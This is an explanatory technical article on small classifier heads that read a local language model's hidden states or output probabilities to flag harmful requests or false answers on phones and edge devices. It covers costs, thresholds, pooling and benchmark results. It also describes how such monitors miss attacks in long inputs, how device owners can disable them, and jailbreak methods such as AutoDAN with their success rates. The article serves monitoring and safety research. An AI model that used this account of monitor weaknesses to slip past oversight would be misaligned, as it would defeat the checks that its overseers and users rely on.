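# Lightweight monitor heads that flag risky behaviour in language models on edge devices

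## What a monitor head is, and why it would run on the device

A monitor head is a small classifier that works alongside a language model. It takes numbers the model has already computed while reading a request or writing an answer and turns them into a risk score, which estimates, for example, how likely it is that the request is harmful or that the answer is false. Phones, laptops and embedded boards (the small computers inside cars, cameras and medical devices) can run language models of up to a few billion parameters without a server. A model that runs on the user's own device is called a local model. The device could still send each request and answer to a cloud judge, a large model on a remote server that assesses the text. A monitor head is for cases where sending them is undesirable or impossible.

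### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose someone types "How do I get into a locked car?" into a chat app on a phone. The app adds a few fixed markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The local model assigns each token a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector, partly in response to earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

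*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two models of about seven billion parameters each. Both had 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per layer, so a classifier could read about 131,000 numbers per token.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the most recent token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next one. The model processes the prompt's tokens together in a phase called prefill, then generates the answer one token at a time in a phase called decoding. A monitor can run in either phase.

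### Where a head can read

The earliest point at which the model has processed the whole request is the end of the prompt. The hidden state of the last prompt token can reflect everything before it, so a head that reads it can raise a flag before the model has written a word. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, placed monitors there and tried six depths, from layer 4 to layer 24. They were linear probes, the simplest kind of head. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

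$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097. To train it, a developer runs labelled prompts through the local model, saves the hidden states, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The local model does not change. Heads can be much larger. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses probes with 12.6 million parameters, which is still under 0.2% of the size of the eight-billion-parameter model they monitor.

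A head can also read the hidden state of each new token during decoding, which lets it catch an answer that turns bad halfway through. The head in *AERIC* (2026) computes a raw score $g_t$ at token $t$ and blends it with the previous running value, $m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$, so that one odd token has limited effect. It flags the answer when $m_t$ reaches a set level. The paper also strictly defines same-pass monitoring. The monitor may use only quantities that ordinary decoding has already produced, and may not run the local model again or repeatedly call a separate guard.

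Many checks that seem to need little computation don't meet that definition. For instance, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) appends the sentence "Note that this is illegal and unethical" to a response and measures how much probability the model assigns to the last three words, so the model has to process the added sentence. Reusing existing computation can cause much less delay than adding to it. On a server graphics card, the *AERIC* head increased average response time by 2.34%, while a separate guard that monitored the answer as it was generated increased it by 79.40%.

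The output probabilities are another reading point, and a head can use them without touching the hidden states. Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shed-Hd*, take the 100 most probable next tokens at each step and compute their entropy,

$$H(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p(i,t)\,\log p(i,t),$$

which is near zero when one token dominates and high when the probability spreads over many. A small neural network then reads the first 64 of these values and classifies the answer as correct or false. The guess behind the method is that wrong answers leave a recognisable pattern of hesitation.

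Last, a monitor can ignore the numbers and read the text, either the prompt or the finished answer. Most such monitors are guard models, which are separate language models or text classifiers that judge requests or answers. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) puts one on a phone, where it reads each prompt and decides whether the local model should answer it. A guard that waits for the finished answer has the most evidence, but by then an app that shows text as the model writes it has already shown the whole answer.

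According to Duan, a guard model reads plain text, so a developer can move it from one local model to another, whereas a head that reads hidden states depends on one model's internals and may stop working when that model changes.

Strictly speaking, hidden states give a head no information beyond what is in the model's full input, because anyone with that input and a copy of the model can recompute them exactly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) writes this as $I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$: once you have everything the model read ($O$), the hidden state ($A$) adds no information about the outcome ($Y$). The hidden state can, however, offer the same information in a form that a very small classifier can use. A guard model has to process the text from scratch, while a head reuses the computation the local model has already done.

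### Early history

Linear probes began as a diagnostic tool for image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, their probes misclassified 94% of test images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, which showed that the categories gradually become separable by a simple weighted sum. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to false statements. They trained a small neural network on language models' hidden states for true and false sentences about five topics, then tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for one language model and 83% for the other, where guessing gives 50%. On 245 sentences written by one of the models, the highest accuracy was 64%.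 Researchers still disagree about what such classifiers detect. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that they rely on superficial resemblance, while *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, whether or not the answer is true.

### What the score is a score of

"Risk" covers several things, and a head detects only the one that its training labels describe. In the locked car example, the request could come from a thief or from someone who left the keys on the seat. The answer could be harmful even if the request was innocent. It could include personal data, such as a real locksmith's name and phone number, or a false statement, such as a description of a method that doesn't work. A request to summarise an email may be harmless but full of personal data, so one head may need to flag it while another should not.

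A monitor's success on one risk is weak evidence that a similar monitor will work for another. Duan trained four monitors, each on its own set of at most 1,000 examples. One detects harmful intent in prompts, another detects personal information in text, a third distinguishes high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones on the same subjects, and the fourth distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. On the unmodified models, the probes for personal information were clearly worse at ranking examples than the probes for unsafe requests, although both read hidden states from the same layers.

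For the head to act early, harmful answers need more detailed labels. The *AERIC* training data mark where the harm begins in an answer, and one part of the head learns to recognise the tokens shortly before that point.

Labels for false statements are harder to get, because somebody has to know the truth. Vathul and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large cloud model, compare each answer with a reference answer, so any mistakes GPT-4o made went into the training data. Azaria and Mitchell had three human judges check the sentences that the model had written, using web searches. The judges agreed on almost everything, but all three marked as false the claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter.

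### From score to flag

The monitor flags any item whose score is at or above a chosen threshold. At a given threshold, recall is the share of risky items that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random risky item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it averages over every possible pair of items, while performance at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores. If those items outscore all the risky ones, the monitor catches nothing at that threshold, even if its AUROC is high. Gao reports a similar case, in which a probe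 on a seven-billion-parameter model had to predict whether the model would carry out malicious instructions planted in its input. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model carried out the instructions at least once. Gao had decided in advance that a firm conclusion would require more than 38 such cases.

Setting the threshold also takes data. The usual method is to score harmless examples not used in training and set the threshold high enough that few of them exceed it. By Gao's formula, certifying a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless examples, and certifying a rate of at most 1% takes at least 299.

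Another common measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The classifier in *LiteLMGuard* had a precision of 97.2%, a recall of 98.4% and an F1 of 97.8% on its developers' test set. But about half the items in that test set were prompts that the language model should not answer, and few people's phones receive such a high proportion of them.

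Suppose instead that 1 request in 1,000 is risky, and that a monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are risky, and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. So 80 of the 1,079 flags are correct, or about 7%. The table shows what happens when one of the two rates improves.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
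|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

When an event is rare, the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can do. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The *LiteLMGuard* classifier had a false-positive rate of 2.9%. If its rates held up at 1 risky request in 1,000, its precision would fall from 97% to about 3%. Cutting false positives tenfold would raise that precision a great deal, while perfect recall would barely change it.

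Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate checks a harmless task ten times, and the checks are independent, Gao calculates a 40% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Checks on neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the chance for a long answer could be much lower than this formula gives, but it cannot be lower than the rate for a single check. For a head that scores every token, the useful measure is the false-positive rate per answer.

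A monitor with 7% precision can still be useful, but its low precision limits what an app should do with a flag. Refusing outright would turn away about twelve harmless requests for every risky one, whereas a short warning or a second, more careful check would inconvenience the user only slightly. *AERIC* likewise treats its score as a risk signal, and leaves open whether the app should stop, ask a clarifying question or pass the case to a person.

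### Why run it on the device, and for whom

Privacy is the most obvious reason to avoid a cloud judge. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a language model that runs inside an Android system service, works without a network connection and sends no data to the cloud. Google recommends it where low cost and privacy are the main concerns. An app that uploaded every conversation for a safety check would lose that privacy. A cloud judge also cannot run when the connection fails, and Vathul and colleagues give vehicles and medical devices as examples of machines that may have to work where the internet is unreliable.

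Delay and cost matter most when the check runs while the model is generating its answer. *AERIC* ran some of its comparison guards once every eight tokens. On that schedule, a cloud judge would need eight round trips for a 64-token answer, and each would cost money.

Local models may also need monitoring more than large ones do. Developers usually quantize a model to fit it on a phone, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nakka and colleagues ran several quantized models on phones and found that three of them answered more than 80% of plainly harmful requests when no guard was in place.

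Improving a monitor's accuracy does not stop a device's owner from removing or bypassing it. A cloud provider can keep its monitor out of the user's reach, but the owner of a phone can delete the app, alter it, or load the same freely available model into another program that has no monitor. The test app for *LiteLMGuard* had a setting that turned the guard off, which the researchers needed for their comparisons. Someone determined to misuse a local model could add a similar setting if the software is open. An employer or school that manages its own devices can make the monitor harder to remove.

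A local monitor is a poor defence against a determined device owner. It can serve people who want it there, such as a user who would like a warning that an answer is probably false, a parent setting up a child's tablet, or an app maker who doesn't want a homework helper explaining how to break into cars.

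## The kinds of head and what each costs by calculation

An app maker who wants a monitor head has to decide how large it should be, which layers and tokens it should read, and how the app will get the hidden states. The computing resources needed for the first two choices are easy to estimate. The estimates below assume a local model with 1.2 billion parameters, 16 layers, a hidden size of 2,048 (the number of values in each hidden state) and 4-bit weights, which take up 600 MB. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B has roughly these dimensions. Running one token through such a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 2.4 billion operations. This excludes the computation for attention to earlier tokens, which is small unless the text is long.

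### Linear probes and small networks

A linear probe on this model has 2,048 weights and a constant, and these 2,049 parameters take up about 4 KB at 16 bits each. Scoring a token takes about 4,100 operations, roughly 1/600,000 of the number the model performs for the same token.

Most of the work of training lies in collecting the hidden states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe heads that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They saved the hidden states of one middle layer to disk, so that they could try many heads without running the language model again. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss,

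$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a risky example and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_i$ is the head's score. A confident wrong score costs far more than a hesitant one.

In a linear probe, each number in the hidden state has the same effect on the weighted sum whatever the other numbers are. A small neural network can let one number change the effect of another. With a single layer of hidden units, its score is

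$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(u \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c) + b\big),$$

where $W$ is a grid of weights, $c$, $u$ and $b$ are further learned values, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ is the linear probe's squeezing function. (Truncated polynomial classifiers get a similar effect by adding products of hidden-state values to a linear probe.) With 256 hidden units, the network has 524,801 parameters, takes 1.05 MB at 16 bits and needs about 1.05 million operations per token. That is 256 times the cost of the linear probe and still about 0.04% of the model's own arithmetic.

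Developers train a network the same way. The network in *Safety Beyond the Interface* reads the last token's final hidden state, and its 12.6 million parameters would take up 25 MB at 16 bits each. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a network to each token separately to estimate whether that token belongs to a false statement. That network reads the layer 95% of the way up the stack, which is layer 15 in a 16-layer model. The choice of layer hardly affects how much computation a head needs, so developers can try several layers.

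Networks are more sensitive than linear probes to the random values they start from. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their heads 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. This typically lowered their weighted error measure by only 0.003 compared with the median version. Replacing an averaged linear probe with the best design lowered it by about 0.039, so a developer with limited time is better off improving the design than repeating the training.

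### From token scores to one score

These formulas score one token, but an app usually needs one verdict for a whole prompt or answer. Let $z_j$ be the head's raw score for token $j$, before the squeezing function. The common ways to combine, or pool, the scores of $n$ tokens are

$$z_{\text{last}} = z_n, \qquad z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j, \qquad z_{\text{max}} = \max_j z_j,$$

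and a moving average like the one in *AERIC*, $m_j = \alpha z_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$, of which the monitor takes the highest value reached.

Last-token pooling takes the least compute because the head runs only once. It can use only the information about earlier text that the last hidden state contains. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that it was consistently worse than averaging at recognising conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They suggest this is because the label often depends on the whole conversation.

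Averaging dilutes a short risky passage. Suppose a 3,000-token document contains a 30-token harmful request, where each harmful token scores 6 and every other token scores −2. The mean is −1.92, close to the −2 of a harmless document. The maximum is 6, so a monitor that uses the maximum would catch the request. But a single high-scoring harmless token can also trigger that monitor. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, about 26% of harmless 3,000-token documents will raise a false alarm.

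A moving average falls between these two but reacts with a short delay. Within three tokens, it covers 87.5% of the distance to a new level with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 66% with *AERIC*'s value of 0.3. A harmful passage of only two or three tokens may end before the average reaches the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues tested most of these choices on heads they had trained only on shorter inputs. The table gives their results for cyberattack requests, alone or inside long stretches of code, and for harmless long inputs.

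| How the head combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token for each attention head | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

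The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far more than a phone's model would normally process, so the size of these failures won't carry over to a phone. Failures on a phone will probably still be in the same direction, since the worked example above needs only 3,000 tokens.

When pooling over tokens, a linear probe gives exactly the same result whether it scores the average of the hidden states or averages the scores for each token. With a network, the order changes both the result and the amount of computation. On a 200-token prompt, running the 256-unit network on every token takes 210 million operations, while averaging the hidden states first takes about 1.5 million.

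Training a head to score partial answers brings a further difficulty, because the label usually covers the whole exchange. An answer can open harmlessly and turn harmful later, and a head that learns to call every token of it harmful will raise alarms on innocent openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who built monitors for Anthropic's Claude models, deal with this in two steps. They first average the raw scores over a window of 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$ at token $t$. Then they weight each position's share of the loss by

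$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 1$. A position where the average is 5 counts about 22,000 times as much as one where it is −5. The head can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange dominates the loss. In their tests on recorded attacks, either step alone let fewer attacks through than neither, and the two together did best.

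For live use, they replace the window with a moving average because it stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. On a phone with a single user, this saves a few dozen bytes, so a developer could just as well keep the window.

### Attention-weighted heads

Instead of fixing the pooling rule in advance, a developer can let the head learn which tokens matter. Each unit of such a head (confusingly, also known as a head) has a query vector $q$ and a value vector $v$. The query sets how much weight a token gets and the value sets what the token contributes:

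$$z_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q\cdot h_j}\,(v\cdot h_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q\cdot h_j}}.$$

A head with several units adds up their results. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the formula reduces to the mean. Kramár and colleagues also pass each hidden state through a small shared network first.

McKenzie and colleagues show that the two vectors can emphasise different words. In one example, the value score was highest at "jammer", but the largest weights were on "research" and "purposes", and the head classed the message as low-stakes.

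EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, published a version with several units and a learned bias towards the start or end of the text. Training ran for 500 steps and began with the query at zero, so the head started out close to mean pooling. The group tested it on two models of about two billion parameters, using classification tasks that ranged from jailbreak prompts to bank enquiries and news topics. With eight units, the head beat mean pooling on most tasks in the first collection of datasets, but with one unit the results were mixed. On the second collection, the head was not clearly better than last-token pooling, even though it can reproduce last-token pooling when its bias is pushed to the limit.

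The optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) also affected the comparison. Mean pooling did better with LBFGS, which suits small problems, than with AdamW, which EleutherAI used for the attention heads. A developer who compares a new head with a badly trained linear probe may credit the new design for a gain that a better optimiser would have given the probe.

On the illustrative model, eight units need about 33,000 parameters, 66 KB and 66,000 operations per token. The formula might seem to require going back over all earlier tokens whenever a new one arrives, but Kramár and colleagues give a way round this. Each unit keeps only its current average $A$ and the logarithm of the sum of weights so far, $Z$. When token $n+1$ arrives, the head computes

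$$\beta = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_{n+1}}}{Z + e^{q\cdot h_{n+1}}}, \qquad A \leftarrow A + \beta\,(v\cdot h_{n+1} - A),$$

updates $Z$ and discards the hidden state. Eight units need 16 stored numbers, however long the text grows.

The sum $Z$ also explains why the attention head missed 87.9% of long attacks. If each of 30 harmful tokens gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they hold 97% of the total weight in a 3,000-token text but only 9% in a 900,000-token text. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the head failed by missing attacks and flagged no harmless long inputs, although they describe it as prone to false alarms on long inputs. Training it on long inputs cut the misses to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. A plain attention head may be good enough for a phone, where prompts rarely exceed a few thousand tokens.

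### Heads that combine layers

The simplest way to use several layers is to join their hidden states end to end and put a linear probe on the result. On the illustrative model, this probe has 32,769 parameters, takes up 66 KB and needs about 66,000 operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues did this with every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Their probe missed about 1.4% of the recorded attacks, and versions that used fewer layers missed more.

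Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, select the useful numbers first. Their head, SIREN, takes the average hidden state over all tokens at each layer and trains a linear probe there, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes most of them towards zero. SIREN ranks the remaining weights and keeps the smallest set that makes up a chosen share of the total. It then multiplies the kept numbers from layer $l$ by

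$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}},$$

where $f_l$ is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets a factor of 1 and the worst gets 0, so the worst layer drops out altogether. A network with two or three hidden layers reads everything that is left.

On Llama-3.2-1B, a share of 60% kept 571 of about 32,700 inputs and gave an average F1 of 84.0%. A share of 90% kept 4,214 inputs and gave 85.8%, and keeping them all gave 85.7%. A developer short of memory could therefore drop over 98% of the inputs and lose less than two points of F1.

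On a four-billion-parameter model, the best single-layer probe, on a middle layer, reached an F1 of about 79%, and SIREN scored roughly eight points higher. Some of the gain may come from SIREN's much larger network rather than from its use of several layers, since the comparison changes both. For this model, SIREN has 14 million trained parameters, which take up 28 MB at 16 bits each.

Training a head that reads more layers takes more storage. For the illustrative model, storing one averaged hidden state per layer for each of SIREN's 236,528 training examples would take 15.5 GB, which fits on a laptop. Storing the hidden states for every token would take about 3.1 TB if each example were 200 tokens long. Kramár and colleagues report that Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing the hidden states during training instead of storing them.

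### Heads and a guard model side by side

A separate guard model with a billion parameters needs 500 MB for its weights at 4 bits. It also needs memory for a cache, a record of earlier tokens that saves the model from processing them again. If the guard has 16 layers and stores 1,024 numbers per layer for each token at 16 bits, a 1,000-token conversation adds 33 MB. The guard also has to process text that the monitored model has already processed, which takes two billion operations per token.

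| Monitor | Parameters | Memory | Operations per token | Size relative to the local model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 2,049 | 4 KB | 4,100 | 0.0007% |
| Attention head, eight units | 33,000 | 66 KB | 66,000 | 0.01% |
| Linear probe, all 16 layers | 33,000 | 66 KB | 66,000 | 0.01% |
| Network, 256 hidden units | 525,000 | 1.05 MB | 1.05 million | 0.17% |
| Separate guard model | 1 billion | 500 MB and a cache | 2 billion | 83% |

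Published estimates of the computation saved vary widely. McKenzie and colleagues estimate a factor of about a million for a head on a 70-billion-parameter model, while Kramár and colleagues estimate a factor of over 10,000. Both assume that the hidden states are already available and require no extra computation.

Jiao and colleagues give a factor of only four because their formula counts four passes for a guard, one for each token of a short verdict, and one pass for SIREN. It treats the first pass as if the input were a single token, although they assume 128. At two operations per parameter for every token, the guard processes 131 tokens. SIREN processes 128 if it has to run the language model itself, and none if the local model has already done so. A head that needs its own run of a billion-parameter model therefore reduces computation very little, and nearly all of the reduction comes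 from reusing the local model's run.

### Why memory sets the speed

Operation counts predict decoding delay poorly. To produce one token, a device has to fetch nearly all of the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight only once before fetching the next. Suppose, in round figures, that a phone can move 60 GB per second from memory and perform a trillion operations per second. Fetching 600 MB of weights takes 10 milliseconds, while the 2.4 billion operations take 2.4 milliseconds. The processor spends most of its time waiting for weights, and the phone can't generate more than 100 tokens per second however fast it calculates.

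Prefill is different because all the prompt's tokens can share one fetch of the weights. For a 200-token prompt, the fetch still takes 10 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes 480, so arithmetic limits the speed.

During decoding, a head's delay depends mainly on its size in memory. On the assumed phone, fetching the linear probe takes 0.07 microseconds. Fetching the 256-unit network takes 17 microseconds, which adds 0.17% to the time per token. That is four times the network's share of the operations, because its weights have 16 bits and the model's have 4. Quantizing the head would close the gap, but few developers would probably do this for such a small head. Quantization matters more for SIREN on a four-billion-parameter model, where scoring every token adds 28 MB, or 1.4%, to the 2 GB of weights fetched per token. A head that runs only once, at the end of the prompt, adds no delay to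 decoding.

The guard model is slow both to read the prompt and to write its verdict. Reading the 200-token prompt takes 400 milliseconds on the assumed phone, and the user notices the whole delay if the app waits for a verdict before answering. Each verdict token after the first takes about 8 milliseconds, the time it takes to fetch 500 MB.

Faster decoding changes the comparison a little, because a fixed delay from the head becomes a larger share of the total time. Google's LiteRT-LM, a program for running language models on phones, in browsers and on small boards, now supports a small "drafter" that proposes several tokens for the main model to check together. *Google LiteRT-LM Speeds up Local Inference up to 2.2x with Gemma 4* (InfoQ, 2026) reports Google's figure of up to 2.2 times the speed. The head also has to skip the hidden states of drafted tokens that the main model rejects, or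 its running average will include text that the user never sees.

### Getting at the hidden states

These sums leave out the time it takes to get a hidden state to the head. On many devices the language model runs on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor, while the app's own code runs on the main processor. Copying a 2,048-number hidden state between them takes very little time, because it is only 4 KB at 16 bits per number. The delay comes mainly from stopping to let the accelerator finish the chosen layer before the main processor reads the result.

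llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models on personal devices, lets a developer see how this works. It treats a run of the model as a graph of operations, and a developer can supply a function, known as an evaluation callback, that llama.cpp calls for each operation in the graph. The sample program llama.cpp's *eval-callback.cpp* shows the sequence. llama.cpp first calls the function to find out whether it wants the result of the operation. If the function returns "true", llama.cpp calls it again once the result exists. When the result sits in the graphics processor's memory, the sample program copies all of it into ordinary memory.

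The sample program requests every result, which is useful for debugging but far too slow for a monitor. A monitor would return "true" only for one layer's output, which it can recognise by name. It could also copy only part of that output, because the copying function accepts a starting point and a length. For a 1,000-token prompt, one layer's output at 32 bits per number is 8 MB, but a last-token head could copy just the final 8 KB.

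Even one stop may take longer than running the head. If each stop takes 0.1 milliseconds (again an assumed figure), a single-layer head adds 1% to a 10-millisecond token, almost all of it waiting. A head that reads all 16 layers during decoding adds 16%. The all-layer linear probe needs much less computation than the 256-unit network, but it could easily be slower on a phone. A developer who can rebuild the model file could avoid most of this delay by making the head part of the graph, so that the accelerator computes the score and returns a single number.

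A head that needs the hidden states of all earlier tokens at once would also need memory to store them. For 4,000 tokens, this would take 16 MB for one layer and 262 MB for all 16 layers, nearly half as much as the model's own weights. None of the pooling methods above requires this, since each can run on a few stored numbers or, for SIREN, on a running average of the numbers it selected.

Not every runtime (the software that executes the model) gives a developer this much access. Even llama.cpp's callback may be inaccessible from another programming language. In a comment in the llama-rs code, a developer complains that llama-cpp-python, the Python version, "doesn't expose internal layer states easily".

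LiteRT-LM has grown quickly in 2026, but Google does not list access to a chosen layer among its features. The list does include function calling, image and audio input, and embedding models. A small classifier could read the vector that an embedding model produces from a text, but the embedding model is separate and would have to process the text again. Version 0.16.0 added ready-made C libraries, which Google says let developers build LiteRT-LM into their own apps without compiling it themselves, but these do not open up the model's layers. The design may also discourage interruptions, since Google's *Fast On-Device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* lists avoiding slow steps between the main processor and graphics processor among the runtime's optimisations.

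vLLM, a server program that runs language models for many users at once, did not return each layer's hidden states by default, partly for speed, according to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Customized Model Generation Verification*. The vLLM project has since described a way to get them that uses its support for drafters. Some drafters take the main model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already has a way to deliver them. A developer can install a dummy drafter that only stores the hidden states it receives. If the drafters in LiteRT-LM also use the main model's hidden states, Google could offer a similar method on phones.

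An app maker has the least control when the operating system or browser supplies the model. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* distinguishes direct use of the runtime from higher-level interfaces such as Android's AICore and the AI functions built into Chrome. An app that sends a prompt to one of these interfaces and gets text back cannot read the model's hidden state. Unless Google adds a head of its own, the app maker can only use monitors that work on text.

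## Experiments on flagging unsafe requests before the model answers

To be useful, a monitor head must catch dangerous requests without repeatedly interrupting harmless ones, however little compute it uses. Researchers have mostly tested this on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts, with the head checking each prompt before the model starts to answer. Several of the models were small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Because these are benchmark experiments, they are better evidence about accuracy than about speed on a phone.

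### Jailbreaks on small chat models

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or writing it in a cipher. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published jailbreak methods on seven models with up to about eight billion parameters. One method, AutoDAN, which generates prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded at least 98% of the time on every model.

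They conclude that small models are more vulnerable than larger ones, but their evidence is mixed. The attacks succeeded less often on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than on the 7-billion version (33% against 44% on average). With Vicuna, another family of chat models, the attacks succeeded more often on the larger version (64% against 55%).

Their defence reads the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer. The head is a support vector machine, which compares the new hidden state $h$ with stored training examples $h_i$:

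$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert h - h_i\rVert^2}.$$

Each exponential is 1 if the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The weights $a_i$ are positive for jailbreaks and negative for harmless prompts, so the score is high when the new prompt lies close to known jailbreaks. If the score is positive, the app refuses. Otherwise the model answers, reusing the computation it has already done on the prompt.

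Mia and colleagues compared this defence with seven others on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, using requests from HarmBench, a collection of 200 harmful tasks. Their head stopped every attack from eight of the nine attack methods and let through 0.74% of attacks from the ninth. The strongest of the other defences, which puts worked examples in the prompt, stopped every attack from six methods and let through at most 5% from each of the other three. This defence added 805 tokens to each prompt and took 1.13 seconds on average, compared with 0.43 seconds for the head. These times come from data-centre and workstation graphics cards.

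Mia and colleagues set aside 200 ordinary instructions to represent harmless use, but the paper gives no false-positive rate. That rate matters because a head that refused everything would also have stopped every attack. The timing is also hard to interpret, because refusing a prompt avoids writing an answer, which is usually the slowest part.

This kind of head can also take much more memory than a linear probe, because it has to keep some of its training examples. If it kept one in ten of the 94,320 prompts that Mia and colleagues collected, storing each as 4,096 16-bit numbers, it would need 77 MB. A developer could probably shrink the head a lot, but would then have to retest it.

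### Harmful content on models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Jiao and colleagues compared heads and guard models more closely. They chose four guards that other developers had fine-tuned from general-purpose models, and trained SIREN, their multi-layer head, on the hidden states of the same general-purpose models. They tested on seven datasets, some with labelled requests and others with labelled answers. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items.

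| Model underneath | SIREN | Matching guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% |

SIREN had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the training portions of the same seven collections. The guards used their own definitions of harm. The smallest Qwen guard caught 95% of harmful items in one collection and only 63% in another, which Jiao and colleagues interpret as inconsistency. The gap could also arise because the guard applies one fixed definition of harm to collections that define it differently. Both Qwen guards beat SIREN on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, and on WildGuardMix, which includes many jailbreaks.

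Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on a collection of reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. SIREN had not trained on this collection, yet it again beat the guards, by an average of 11.2 F1 points for the eight-billion-parameter models. This makes it less likely that SIREN had merely memorised the quirks of its seven training collections, but the test covers a model's own writing rather than users' requests.

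SIREN looks like a good choice for an app that already uses Qwen3-0.6B as its local model. An app with a different local model would have to run Qwen3-0.6B as well, which takes 300 MB at 4-bit precision and loses most of the speed advantage.

### A few hundred labels and a shared pass

A developer can train a fairly effective head with much less data. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) mainly studied 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Llorente-Saguer trained each head on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and used another 100 prompts to choose the layer.

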